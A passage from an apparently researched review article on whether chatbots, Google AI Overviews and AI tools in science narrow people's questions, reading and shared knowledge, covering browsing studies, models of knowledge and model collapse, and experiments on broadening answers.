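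The second comparison avoids the problem of households choosing when to start, because OpenAI set the date, 5 February. It covers 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account and 429 that used Gemini but not ChatGPT. After that date, ChatGPT use rose in the first group relative to the second. The estimated change in conventional searches was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.7 searches a week. An earlier version of the study found a 9.4% fall, according to the trade site PPC Land, so the overall result seems to depend on the method.

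Searches did fall by 3.7 a week, or 36%, in households that had made fewer than about 18.5 a week. The estimate for heavier searchers was a rise, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The lighter searchers' ChatGPT use rose by only 0.11 sessions a week, so each extra session would have had to replace about 34 searches to explain the whole drop. ChatGPT may also have replaced searches within sessions that would have happened anyway, and the records capture few conversations by people without accounts. If these don't explain the rest of the drop, part of it must have another cause.

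Neither comparison covers which questions moved from search engines to chatbots, but an earlier study gives some indication. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes the study, which followed 2,041 people who took up chatbots in their first year. Their use of search engines hardly changed for about five months and then fell by 21.7%. Searches containing words such as "how" and "why" dropped sharply, while searches for a named website held steady.

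This means that search logs alone can give a misleading measure of how varied people's questions are. If people take their "why" questions to a chatbot and keep using Google to find websites, their Google searches will become less varied even if they ask about as many things as before. The five-month delay also means that short studies can miss the change. Gholami and colleagues found that people who adopted a chatbot searched more for a while and visited more distinct websites, but the researchers followed them for only 12 weeks.

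### Where chatbots send people

Shi and colleagues found that people visited another website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Over ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another site. People use ChatGPT and Google for different tasks, and some, such as checking a draft, don't require another website. But the gap between the two rates was about as large when the researchers compared sessions that took place amid similar browsing.

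The visits that did come from ChatGPT went to different kinds of sites than those from Google. The share going to reference sites was 13.1 percentage points larger, and the share going to social media was 15.7 points smaller. AI search citations show a similar pattern, favouring encyclopedias over forums.

Across all households, visits from ChatGPT were more spread out across websites than visits from Google. The chance that two randomly chosen visits led to the same website was about 0.5% for ChatGPT and 1.9% for Google. But within a household, visits from ChatGPT were no more spread out than visits from Google, and they were more concentrated in weeks with at least five visits from each. Different households seem to have gone from ChatGPT to different small sets of sites.

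ChatGPT's links lead to a wider range of sites, but this has little effect on what people read overall, because ChatGPT sent about 168,000 visits to other sites while Google sent 31 million. The loss of conventional searches could matter more. In the study of early chatbot users, traffic to the 500 largest websites did not fall significantly, but traffic to about 4.5 million mostly small sites, which together received a quarter of all traffic, fell by 41.8%. People's reading could therefore become more concentrated on large sites, despite the range of ChatGPT's links.

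### Google's AI Overviews

Many people get AI answers without opening a chatbot. The Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* covers the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview.

| What people did next | With an Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

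People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits. The Pew researchers counted a session as ended if someone left the browser for at least five seconds, so they could have counted a person who paused to answer a text message as ending the session. They collected the result pages in April, weeks after many of the searches, so they may have misclassified some of them.

Some of the gap in clicks comes from the kinds of query that get Overviews, rather than from the Overviews themselves. According to Xu and colleagues, Google's stated policy is to show an Overview when it would add something to the ordinary results and the system has high confidence in its quality. Someone who types "reddit" wants to visit Reddit, so they get no Overview and click a link. A question about how much caffeine green tea contains may well get an Overview, but without one, the person might have read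 the number in the preview text under a link and still not clicked.

The Pew researchers found that Overviews were more common for longer queries, those starting with a question word and those with both a noun and a verb. The gaps remained significant after they adjusted for these features and for differences between people. These adjustments are rough, though, because "what time is it in Tokyo" and "what is keeping me awake" both start with a question word, but only the second calls for much reading.

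Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, separated the two explanations with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It still recorded which searches would have produced an Overview.

| Clicks to other websites per search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
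|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Hiding the Overviews raised clicks from 0.38 to 0.61 on the searches that trigger them and made no significant difference on the others. The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the type of query matters. The two kinds of search differ by 0.25 clicks with Overviews shown and by 0.05 with them hidden, and only the queries can explain the difference that remains. So about a fifth of the gap came from the queries and the rest from the Overviews. By the same calculation, the queries account for about a third of the gap in the share of searches without any click. The proportions may have been different in the Pew data, because Overviews appeared on 42% of searches in the experiment and on far fewer in March 2025.

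In the same experiment, people with Overviews made 98 searches over the two weeks. People without them made about 5 fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 fewer to 12 more. The share of searches that triggered an Overview, or would have, was also similar in the two groups (43% with Overviews and 41% without). Overviews clearly changed how much people read on other websites, but there was no sign that they changed how often people searched. Agarwal and Sen have not reported whether Overviews changed the range of topics people searched for.

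A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Its members clicked on other sites even less often, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 for people with ordinary Google. But many of them left the study or found ways around the extension, so those who remained may not be typical.

Gholami and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern across whole search sessions. Sessions with an Overview covered 17.2 websites on average, compared with 12.1 for sessions without one. But they counted a session as having an Overview if one appeared at any point, so sessions with more searches had more chances to include one. Adjusting for session length and type of query reduced the difference to 1.7 websites, and some of that could still reflect the number of searches.

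### What scientists study and what they cite

Scientific papers are a public record of what researchers chose to explore and what they read along the way. Two very large studies of this record seem to disagree about whether AI narrows those choices.

Hao and colleagues published their full results in *Nature* in 2026. They analyzed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, from 1980 to 2025, and used a language model to identify 310,957 that applied AI methods. The range of topics, measured by the largest distance from the centre, was 4.63% smaller in AI papers than in other papers. AI papers were also more concentrated on a separate entropy measure. The contraction appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

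Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many researchers gather around a few popular results without engaging with each other's work.

These results don't establish that science as a whole has narrowed, because they compare two sets of papers and the AI papers are only 0.75% of the total. Part of the contraction could also reflect shared methods. The embeddings came from titles and abstracts, so two AI papers that both mention neural networks may lie close together even if one is about skin cancer and the other about asteroids. Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data. Scientists in those areas may have taken up AI because it suited the topics they already studied.

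The second study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used 246 million views and downloads of papers on the preprint site arXiv. Kusumegi and colleagues compared how reading changed among visitors from Bing and visitors from Google after Microsoft added an AI chat to Bing in February 2023. The rate at which visitors from Bing opened books rose by 26.3% relative to the rate for visitors from Google. The papers they opened were also newer, by about two months at the median, and had fewer citations.

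The researchers then looked at what scientists cited, using 101.6 million citations from papers on three preprint sites. They used the wording of abstracts to identify authors who had started to write with AI, and compared them with similar authors who had not. The AI users became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were 0.38 years younger on average and had a 2.3% lower citation impact.

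Kusumegi and colleagues call this a more diverse range of sources, but they measured the sources' type, age and prominence, not their variety. If everyone switched from the same ten famous papers to the same ten new ones, the sources would be younger and less cited but no more varied. They also say they can't establish cause and effect. Bing's new chat may have attracted different people to Bing, for instance, and not everyone who arrived from Bing had used the chat.

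The two studies can both be right because they cover different tools and different choices. The *Nature* study mostly covers AI tools other than chatbots. The most common include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and the kind of neural network often used to analyze images. These tools work best where there is a lot of data, so they may influence what scientists study. A chatbot or AI search engine may influence what scientists find to read about a topic they have already chosen. Researchers could all work on the same well-documented disease while each citing an obscure book they would otherwise have missed.

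Even within the *Nature* study, the result depended on what was compared. AI papers as a group covered a smaller range than non-AI papers, but the papers that followed from a single AI paper covered a range 3.46% wider than those that followed from a single non-AI paper.

An AI tool that fills gaps in the data can broaden what scientists study instead of drawing them towards topics that already have plenty of data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) examined AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins that had no known structure grew by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold supplied information that these neglected proteins had lacked, so the growth fits the idea that research follows the available data. Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug development.

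### Signs of reliance and the missing next question

Browsing data can show that people rely on AI answers, but not whether they rely on them too much. The clearest sign of reliance is that people stop typing "why" questions, for example, into a search engine after months of using a chatbot. That could be a sensible choice if the chatbot gives better answers.

It is harder to tell whether people stop searching too early. The experiment with hidden Overviews shows that an AI summary makes people less likely to open a website, but we would also need evidence that another page would have given them something they needed. People rated Google equally highly with and without Overviews, but they couldn't take into account information they never saw. If the summary left out breathing disorders, the bad sleeper might still be satisfied and stop searching.

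People clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits, but that figure leaves out those who checked an answer in some other way. The Pew researchers also recorded at most three sources per Overview. In Iannelli and Ai's data, people used a search engine after their last message to the assistant in 24.4% of sessions. Even if all of those searches were checks, about three-quarters of sessions ended without such a check. Some of those people may not have needed one, because they had asked for a poem or had read several pages beforehand.

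None of these studies compares what people asked after a broad answer with what they asked after a narrow one. Iannelli and Ai kept no text from people's messages, and Shi and colleagues had only web addresses and technical records. But two of the datasets could help researchers study what people ask next.

Agarwal and Sen could sort each person's searches into topics and compare the range of topics between people who saw AI Overviews and people who did not. With the 713 people who stayed for the full two weeks, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. This would test the effect of adding an AI answer to a search page, not the effect of making that answer narrower.

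Gholami and colleagues recorded the same people's chatbot conversations and web searches. They could check how often people whose chats stayed on one subject later searched for another, and whether the chatbot's answers had mentioned the new subject. Their sample of 226 people was large enough to estimate what share of people's questions is missing from chat logs, but probably too small to detect a small effect of the answers on what people ask next.

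## From single conversations to long-run knowledge

Suppose narrow answers make people's next questions 0.5% narrower. This would affect long-run knowledge only if the narrowing outlasted the conversation, pushed different people towards the same subjects, and changed what they write, teach or pass on to the next model. Even then, the loss would keep growing only if nothing restored the lost variety. The worry is knowledge collapse, a lasting fall in the range of knowledge that a society uses and passes on.

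The long-run loss of variety depends heavily on how quickly variety recovers. If each month a society loses 0.5% of its original variety and regains a share r of what is missing, the total loss settles at 0.5%/r. That is 5% if r is 10%, and 50% if r is 1%. If r is zero, the loss continues until no variety is left. Nobody has measured r, and it can't be worked out from a better estimate of the effect per turn.

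A feedback loop can run forever without erasing variety. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe a model in which each writer's style is a mixture of their own preferred style and an AI's. If the AI's style has a weight of 0.3 for everyone, the differences between writers settle at 70% of the differences between their preferred styles. Retraining the AI on the writers' texts changes the style they are drawn towards, but not the size of these differences, because the writers' preferences stay the same.

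The model covers style rather than questions, but it shows that a prediction of collapse has to assume that whatever would otherwise restore variety or correct errors has been weakened. Each of the models below includes an assumption of this kind.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the belief model of Qiu and colleagues, one AI and many users estimate the same unknown number, such as how many minutes of sleep a person loses by drinking coffee in the afternoon. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements, and their average is the user's private belief. The user merges this with the AI's belief to form a combined belief. The AI learns from everyone's combined beliefs, and the process repeats.

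Users and the AI both treat what they hear from each other as independent evidence, even though the AI's belief already includes what users told it. They therefore count the same measurements again each time information passes from users to the AI and back.

The model measures confidence as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, and precisions add up when beliefs merge. Let n be the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the AI's. If every user's precision rises by 1, then:

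1. the AI's precision rises by nλ₁, because it learns from all n users;
2. each user's precision rises by a further nλ₁λ₂, because the user learns from the AI.

The threshold is therefore nλ₁λ₂ = 1. This product is the loop gain for confidence in a belief, not for question diversity. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, it is exactly 1. Weights of 0.09 give 0.81, and weights of 0.11 give 1.21.

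To see what happens to early errors, suppose each user takes one measurement per trip round the loop. At a gain of 0.81, each measurement eventually counts 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.3 times. Old and new measurements count about equally, so the first round's share of the total weight shrinks towards zero as measurements accumulate. At a gain of 1.21, the weight of old measurements grows by at least 21% per trip, while each new measurement starts from 1. However long people go on measuring, the first round keeps about 17% of the total weight and the first ten rounds keep 85%, so later evidence can't outweigh them.

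According to the theorem, users' combined beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1 if nλ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. (The printed version uses the symbol for the private belief. This is apparently a mistake, because the proof follows the combined belief, and the private belief always approaches the truth as it averages more independent measurements.) At exactly 1, people still reach the truth but become overconfident on the way. Simulations with gains of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 matched these predictions.

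The final belief can miss the truth and still be close to it. In the example with a gain of 1.21, the final belief is about as accurate as an average of 1,000 separate measurements, so its typical error is about 3% of the error in one measurement. A large error would require early measurements that were mostly wrong in the same direction. Beliefs also become alike on both sides of the threshold, because below it everyone converges on the truth. A fall in the diversity of beliefs is therefore weak evidence that people have settled on something false.

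The result also depends on whether the AI treats its users' beliefs as separate sources or as one. If it adds up the beliefs of a million users separately and λ₂ is 0.1, the gain passes 1 as soon as λ₁ exceeds 0.00001, which makes a false consensus look almost inevitable. If it treats their average as one source, each user's weight is 1/n and the gain is λ₂, however many users there are. The gain would then exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

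How often the AI learns, and from whom, may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a separate model of an AI that pools people's beliefs. In the model, if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across a broad range of settings. Replacing several specialized AIs with a single global one also worsens learning about at least one part of the subject.

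### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and the "authority" they consulted. The authority formed its opinion from the group's, and each simulated person then updated their own. On all four topics, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one 200-round run, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The researchers report that the result held across eight runs.

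The instructions made convergence likely. They described the authority as an expert, gave each agent a level of trust in it, and told agents to take a clear stance and not call the issue complex. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs, and no new evidence arrived. Under these rules, opinions can disappear through repeated copying alone. The agents were also all copies of one model, so any leaning in that model affected them all. A comparison with an authority that never learned from the group would show how much of the convergence came from the loop.

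The researchers say the simulation is simplified and want future versions to include new evidence. Its most useful finding is that opinions lost variety well before they settled, so a fall in diversity could be an early warning, though not proof.

### When rare knowledge costs more than common knowledge

Users in the belief model never stop taking measurements. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, drops that assumption. People in this model can learn in the traditional way, which draws on the full range of knowledge, or use AI, which is easier but returns mostly what is common. They choose whichever benefits them more personally. What they learn goes into a public pool of the 100 most recent samples.

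The true range of knowledge follows a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavy tails (a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom). The pool's distance from that curve measures how much the public is missing. In the default version, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth with a 20% discount on AI than with no discount. Wider tails, meaning more knowledge far from the centre, make the loss worse.

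A rough calculation shows why items from the tails become scarce. About 7% of this curve lies more than 2 units from the centre. If everyone samples the whole curve, a pool of 100 items contains about seven of these rare ones. If nine people in ten switch to an AI that never returns them, the pool contains 0.7 on average, and about half the time it contains none. People who see none may conclude that the tails contain nothing worth finding.

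People in Peterson's model can escape the narrowing by deliberately seeking rare knowledge, if they realize its value. The source also stays intact, so if everyone returned to the traditional method, 100 new samples would refill the pool. Real sources can disappear, as the Roman recipe for concrete did, so the model may understate how lasting a loss would be. The 2.3 figure, however, comes from chosen settings, not from data on people or AI systems. It illustrates that a modest discount can have a large effect, but it is not a forecast.

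### When an answer replaces the effort of finding out

Someone who works out why they sleep badly also learns facts about sleep that can help others. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this by-product in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. Effort to learn produces both, but people weigh only the benefit to themselves. An AI that gives accurate personal advice makes that effort less worthwhile, so people contribute less to general knowledge.

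The stock also loses value because the world changes. If X is the precision of general knowledge, e is effort, k is the amount of public knowledge that a unit of effort adds, and D is the amount of change, then

1/(next X) = D + 1/(X + ke).

Knowledge can collapse if the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage fall in effort when the reward for it falls by 1%, is above 4. Once general knowledge, X, is scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to √X, because facts about one's own case are useless without general knowledge, so the effort people make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. When the elasticity is above 4, that exponent is above 2, so as X shrinks, the effort people make falls faster than the effort needed.

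If the stock halves, maintaining it takes a quarter of the earlier effort. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half the earlier effort, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only an eighth, so the stock keeps declining.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of the AI's advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Settles above zero, but lower when the advice is more accurate |
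| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Survives if the initial stock is large enough, otherwise disappears |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Disappears whatever the initial stock |

People can end up worse off even without a collapse. More accurate advice may help at first, but beyond some level the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain. Better sharing of what people learn helps protect against this, but the accuracy a society can tolerate rises slowly, with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge.

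An elasticity above 4 is a strong response, since a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by more than a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the prediction of collapse depends on this number, which nobody has measured. They argue that professional standards, curiosity and obligation may keep people learning. People may also put the effort they save into harder problems, and the solutions could add to public knowledge.

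The best evidence they discuss comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. This fits the model, but as Kallel and El Louadi point out, programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats or company documents. We also can't convert this fall into an elasticity without knowing how much the reward for asking in public fell. The elasticity is about 4 if the reward fell by 7%, but 1 if it fell by 25%. Their own formula measures how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, not to the reward for effort, so we couldn't compare an estimate based on it with the threshold of 4.

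Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone in a generation as identical and doesn't let generations overlap, so no older people are around to pass on what they know. The objection has some force, because Acemoglu and colleagues show in an extension that general knowledge can't fall to zero if a constant amount of new knowledge arrives from outside. They have AI-generated data in mind, but a few people who keep learning and sharing what they learn, regardless of what the AI offers, would have the same mathematical effect, though knowledge could still settle at a low level.

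Another extension weakens the link between private effort and public knowledge, which raises the critical elasticity. For example, if doubling effort raises the public by-product by only 41%, collapse requires an elasticity above 8. The link probably varies by field. A programmer's public question helps others directly, while the bad sleeper's private experiments may help nobody else.

### When models learn from other models

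The range of knowledge can also shrink inside AI systems. Model collapse is the loss of quality and rare content when models train on text that earlier models generated. Any finite sample of text misses some rare items, and the next model can't learn what its training text doesn't contain.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, traced this process in a simple word-prediction model of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each of 12 generations trained on text produced by the previous one, mixed with varying amounts of fresh text from the book.

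| Training text for each generation | Rare words remaining after 12 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| All earlier training text kept | 100% |

Selecting output that looks typical can speed up the loss of rare words. In a test with a 125-million-parameter neural network, keeping a random half of each generation's output left 57% of rare words after ten generations, while keeping the half that the model gave the highest probability left 5%.

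A short formula summarizes the process. Let φ be the chance that fresh human text contains a given fact, σ the chance that copied text preserves it, and u the chance that it becomes outdated between generations. The share of such facts that the models hold then settles at

φ / [1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u)].

If φ is 0.3, σ is 0.8 and no facts change, the share is 68%. If a fifth of facts change each generation, it is 54%. The loop gain, (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u), is always below 1 when φ is positive. The share can fall to zero only if people stop supplying new text altogether or developers stop using it.

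These experiments used models far smaller than current chatbots, and developers don't usually discard all their old data. So the experiments are better evidence of the mechanism than of how fast it would operate today.

Chatbots that search the web can also find their own earlier answers without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that answers collapse when the documents a model retrieves are ones it wrote itself. The problem could also spread through human writing. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article around its list, the article repeats the model's choices in the journalist's own words. *RAG Collapse* points out that software that detects AI-written text would not flag that article.

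In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) ask how such a decline would affect people's well-being. In their model, pairs of people produce something together, and each person can do their share of the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. AI is cheaper than human work but performs worse as more people use it.

When people would do a task without AI, and AI's quality falls steeply as its use grows, the model predicts that some people will use AI, others will do the work themselves, and people will be worse off. With the paper's example values, half of them use AI, and the average net benefit falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Each user saves effort but lowers the quality of the work that others share. Habit can make this worse if people who start using AI for chores then use it for work where it does harm.

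In the model, AI makes people better off on tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as routine transcription, even if its quality declines. The model's central assumption is also open to doubt, because AI systems have improved while their use has grown. Any harm from training on AI text has therefore so far been smaller than the gains from other sources, and the model's result would apply only if the harm came to exceed those gains.

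### People who check and relearn

Copying from an AI resembles copying from other people, which biologists and anthropologists have modelled for decades. In a 1988 model by Alan Rogers, copying spreads because it takes less effort than finding things out. But copied information becomes outdated as the world changes, and copying keeps spreading until people are no better off than if nobody had copied. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

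Le applies this idea to people who can either ask a model or find out a fact themselves. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out subtracts 0.3, leaving 0.7. While the model is right more than 70% of the time, asking is worth more, so more people ask. Fewer people then write down anything new, which makes the next model less accurate. The process stops at 70% accuracy, where asking and finding out are equally good. If 5% of facts change per generation, about 12% of the training text must still come from people who found things out.

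People then gain exactly as much as they did before the model existed. This result depends on learning taking the same effort for everyone. When that effort is spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 across people, the average gain is 0.84 with the model and 0.70 without it, and those who find learning hardest benefit most.

The outcome changes if people check an answer and relearn the fact when the answer is wrong. If each check deducts 0.05 from the gain, the average gain still rises to about 0.93, and the habit is stable because each person who adopts it benefits. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile as long as the deduction is less than 0.21. In related simulations that Le describes, Collins and colleagues (2026) also found that people escape the paradox if they can relearn after copying fails.

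Checking corrects false answers but may not correct narrow ones. If the bad sleeper reads that coffee, screens and irregular bedtimes disturb sleep, every check will confirm it, and none will reveal that the answer left out breathing disorders. Nobody has tested these predictions with real users, and the model assumes that a check always catches a mistake.

### Forces that restore or add variety

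New evidence helps in most of these models. Fresh samples refill Peterson's public pool, and fresh text restores rare words. But new evidence doesn't help in the belief model above the threshold, because the weight of early beliefs grows faster than new evidence can arrive. For it to help, people would have to trust the AI less, or the AI would have to learn less from them. Qiu and colleagues leave open how fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge would interact with the loop.

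AI can also discover things that no person has told it. Acemoglu and colleagues give examples from games, algorithm design and mathematical proof, where a program can test whether a result is correct. Such discoveries add to shared knowledge without human effort. They help least with questions whose answers nobody can check quickly, such as how a childhood illness affects old age.

Finally, people may ask new kinds of questions. WildChat users kept finding new uses for chatbots while their phrasing settled, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that such exploration could explain why some of their diversity scores rose. Most of the models above take the range of subjects as given, so they can't capture this growth. But even a society that asks about more subjects than ever could lose old knowledge, such as how to repair a particular kind of loom.

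### Which parameters could researchers measure?

None of these models includes question diversity, so the 0.50 percent association from the chat logs can't be used directly as a parameter in any of them. Other findings come closer to matching the models' parameters.

| Quantity in the models | Closest evidence so far | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Weight that people give the AI's belief | Chatbots that agreed with users shifted their attitudes slightly | The AI's influence relative to people's own evidence |
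| Weight that the AI gives users' beliefs | None; the breaks at model updates don't isolate it | How user data change a new model's answers |
| How much rare knowledge AI omits | Search pages contained 18.7% more varied claims than the broadest model's answers | Which omitted claims are rare and useful |
| How readily people switch to cheaper answers | Showing AI Overviews cut clicks to other websites by 38% on the searches that trigger them | Whether the lost visits would have led to rare knowledge |
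| Elasticity of effort | Questions on Stack Overflow fell by a quarter | The change in the reward for effort, and where the effort went |
| Supply of fresh human knowledge | Small training experiments show that it matters | Its share of new training text, including human articles based on AI answers |

Kallel and El Louadi think researchers could use field data to estimate how effort responds to AI and how fast general knowledge becomes outdated. They expect the public value of each person's effort to be the hardest to estimate, because researchers would need something that changed it without affecting anything else.

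The weight that people give the AI's belief is probably the easiest to measure. A researcher could ask someone how much sleep they lose after an afternoon coffee, show them a chatbot's estimate and ask again. If they first guess 60 minutes, see an estimate of 30 and change their answer to 50, they have moved a third of the way. If both estimates seemed equally precise to them, this implies a trust weight of 0.5. Measuring the weight that the AI gives people's beliefs requires access to its training. A company could train two copies of a model, leaving one group's conversations out of the training data for one copy, and compare their answers.

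## Reducing the narrowing and checking that it worked

Designers can try to weaken the feedback loop by broadening the answers, rewording narrow questions before the system answers them, or encouraging people to ask about more things. Experiments show that broader answers can change what people believe, and that on-screen cues can sometimes broaden what they ask. No experiment has tested whether broader answers also broaden the next question.

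### The narrow search effect

People tend to word searches to fit what they already believe, and search engines return results that match the wording. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examined this combination in 21 studies with 9,906 people.

They first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, such as caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and what search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypotheses rated which way each term leaned. The correlation between belief and search term ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 across topics. It was 0.34 among 713 people who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of these people said they had worded the search to confirm their belief.

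These correlations are modest. Even at 0.34, beliefs account for only about 12% of the variation in how search terms leaned. On the six set topics, just 9–34% of terms leaned either way.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two oppositely slanted terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. In a follow-up, people saw identical results under different search terms and their beliefs did not differ, so the effect came from the results and not from the wording of the terms.

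ChatGPT's answers had a similar effect. Among 774 people who read GPT-3.5's answers to slanted queries, beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky concludes that a short caveat at the end is not enough. Newer models may give more balanced answers to the same queries.

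The effect is smaller when people choose their own terms, because many of those terms are neutral. In a study of 751 people, half used a caffeine search term of their own and half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Earlier beliefs predicted later ones slightly less well with the broad term (regression coefficient 0.55) than with people's own terms (0.64). By the published estimates, the slant of people's own terms explained about 7% of the link between their earlier and later beliefs.

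### Prompting people or changing the results

Leung and Urminsky then tested several remedies.

| Remedy | People | Effect on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a second search | 130 | Earlier beliefs predicted final ones no less well |
| Asking people beforehand how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs | 431 | The gap between people assigned opposite terms fell from 1.67 to 0.87 points |
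| Replacing people's own search results with broad ones | 770 | Average belief rose from 3.28 to 3.88 |
| Alternating people's own results with broad ones | 193 | Average belief rose from 4.22 to 4.72 |
| Giving a broad chatbot answer instead of a narrow one | 793 | Average belief rose from 3.40 to 3.98 |

The researchers conclude that changing the algorithm works better than prompting the user, but the evidence for this is weak because no study randomly assigned people to one kind of remedy or the other. Thinking about the opposite term also halved the gap, a large effect for a single question. The study of second searches had only about 65 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

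The chatbot study is the most relevant here. People wrote a query about how age affects mental abilities, and the chatbot answered in at most about 250 words. Its instructions were to give one group the most relevant and accurate answer, and to give the other group pros and cons and several perspectives. The broad answers left people with more positive beliefs about ageing, by about 0.4 standard deviations. But a more positive belief isn't necessarily more accurate, and the study didn't measure accuracy.

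People rated the broad and narrow answers as similarly useful and relevant. With 793 people, the study could have missed a small loss of usefulness, but probably not one above a quarter of a standard deviation. The studies of broader search results also found no significant loss.

All these studies used people's beliefs as the outcome, not their next question. The chatbot study could have measured what people asked next by giving them an empty box and inviting them to ask something else. The study of second searches collected another query from half its participants, but the article reports only their final beliefs.

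A system can also broaden the question before answering it. According to Urminsky, an early AI version of Bing sometimes turned a slanted query about nuclear energy into one about its pros and cons. The narrow search effect disappeared where Bing did this, but remained for queries about caffeine.

Another option is to let people choose a broader search. In a survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button, although many of them might never click it. A menu of topics beside the chat might also help, as it seemed to in the live-events experiment.

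### Cues and copilots

Some interfaces prompt people to reflect on what they haven't asked. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), 40 students used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to research AI's impact on education. Half received cues such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" A researcher watching their screens sent the cues, though the students thought they came from the system.

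Students with cues asked about an average of 4.90 topics, compared with 2.60 for students without them (p = 0.006). They also typed more queries, 6.20 compared with 4.25, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.053). The differences may be partly because the cues kept people searching. Six of the 20 students without cues stopped within ten minutes, compared with one student who had them. The researchers also counted pros and cons as separate topics, so a cue about missing perspectives could raise the topic count even if the student stayed on the same subject.

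Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) automated the cues in *MetaCues* and tested them on 146 people. Participants researched either a social media ban for under-16s or whether students should be allowed to listen to music during exams. For each person, the researchers measured the average distance between their queries and the centre of those queries.

| Average per person | Music, no cues | Music, cues | Social media, no cues | Social media, cues |
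|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of queries | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Number of queries | 5.95 | 9.25 | 7.39 | 7.35 |

With cues, the spread was significantly higher for music (p = 0.045) but not for social media (p = 0.27). The result for music would not be significant after correcting for testing two topics. The cues had no significant effect on the number of queries.

The measure of spread also tends to rise with the number of queries. Someone who types one query scores zero, because that query is its own centre. If all pairs of a person's queries have the same cosine, ρ, the score for n queries is

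1 − √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.42, this gives 0.28 for 5.95 queries and 0.30 for 9.25. More than a third of the difference for music could therefore come from the number of queries alone. Comparing each person's first five queries would avoid this problem.

People with cues were also more confident in their final opinions. That is a benefit only if the opinions were better founded, and Singh and colleagues have not yet analyzed whether they were.

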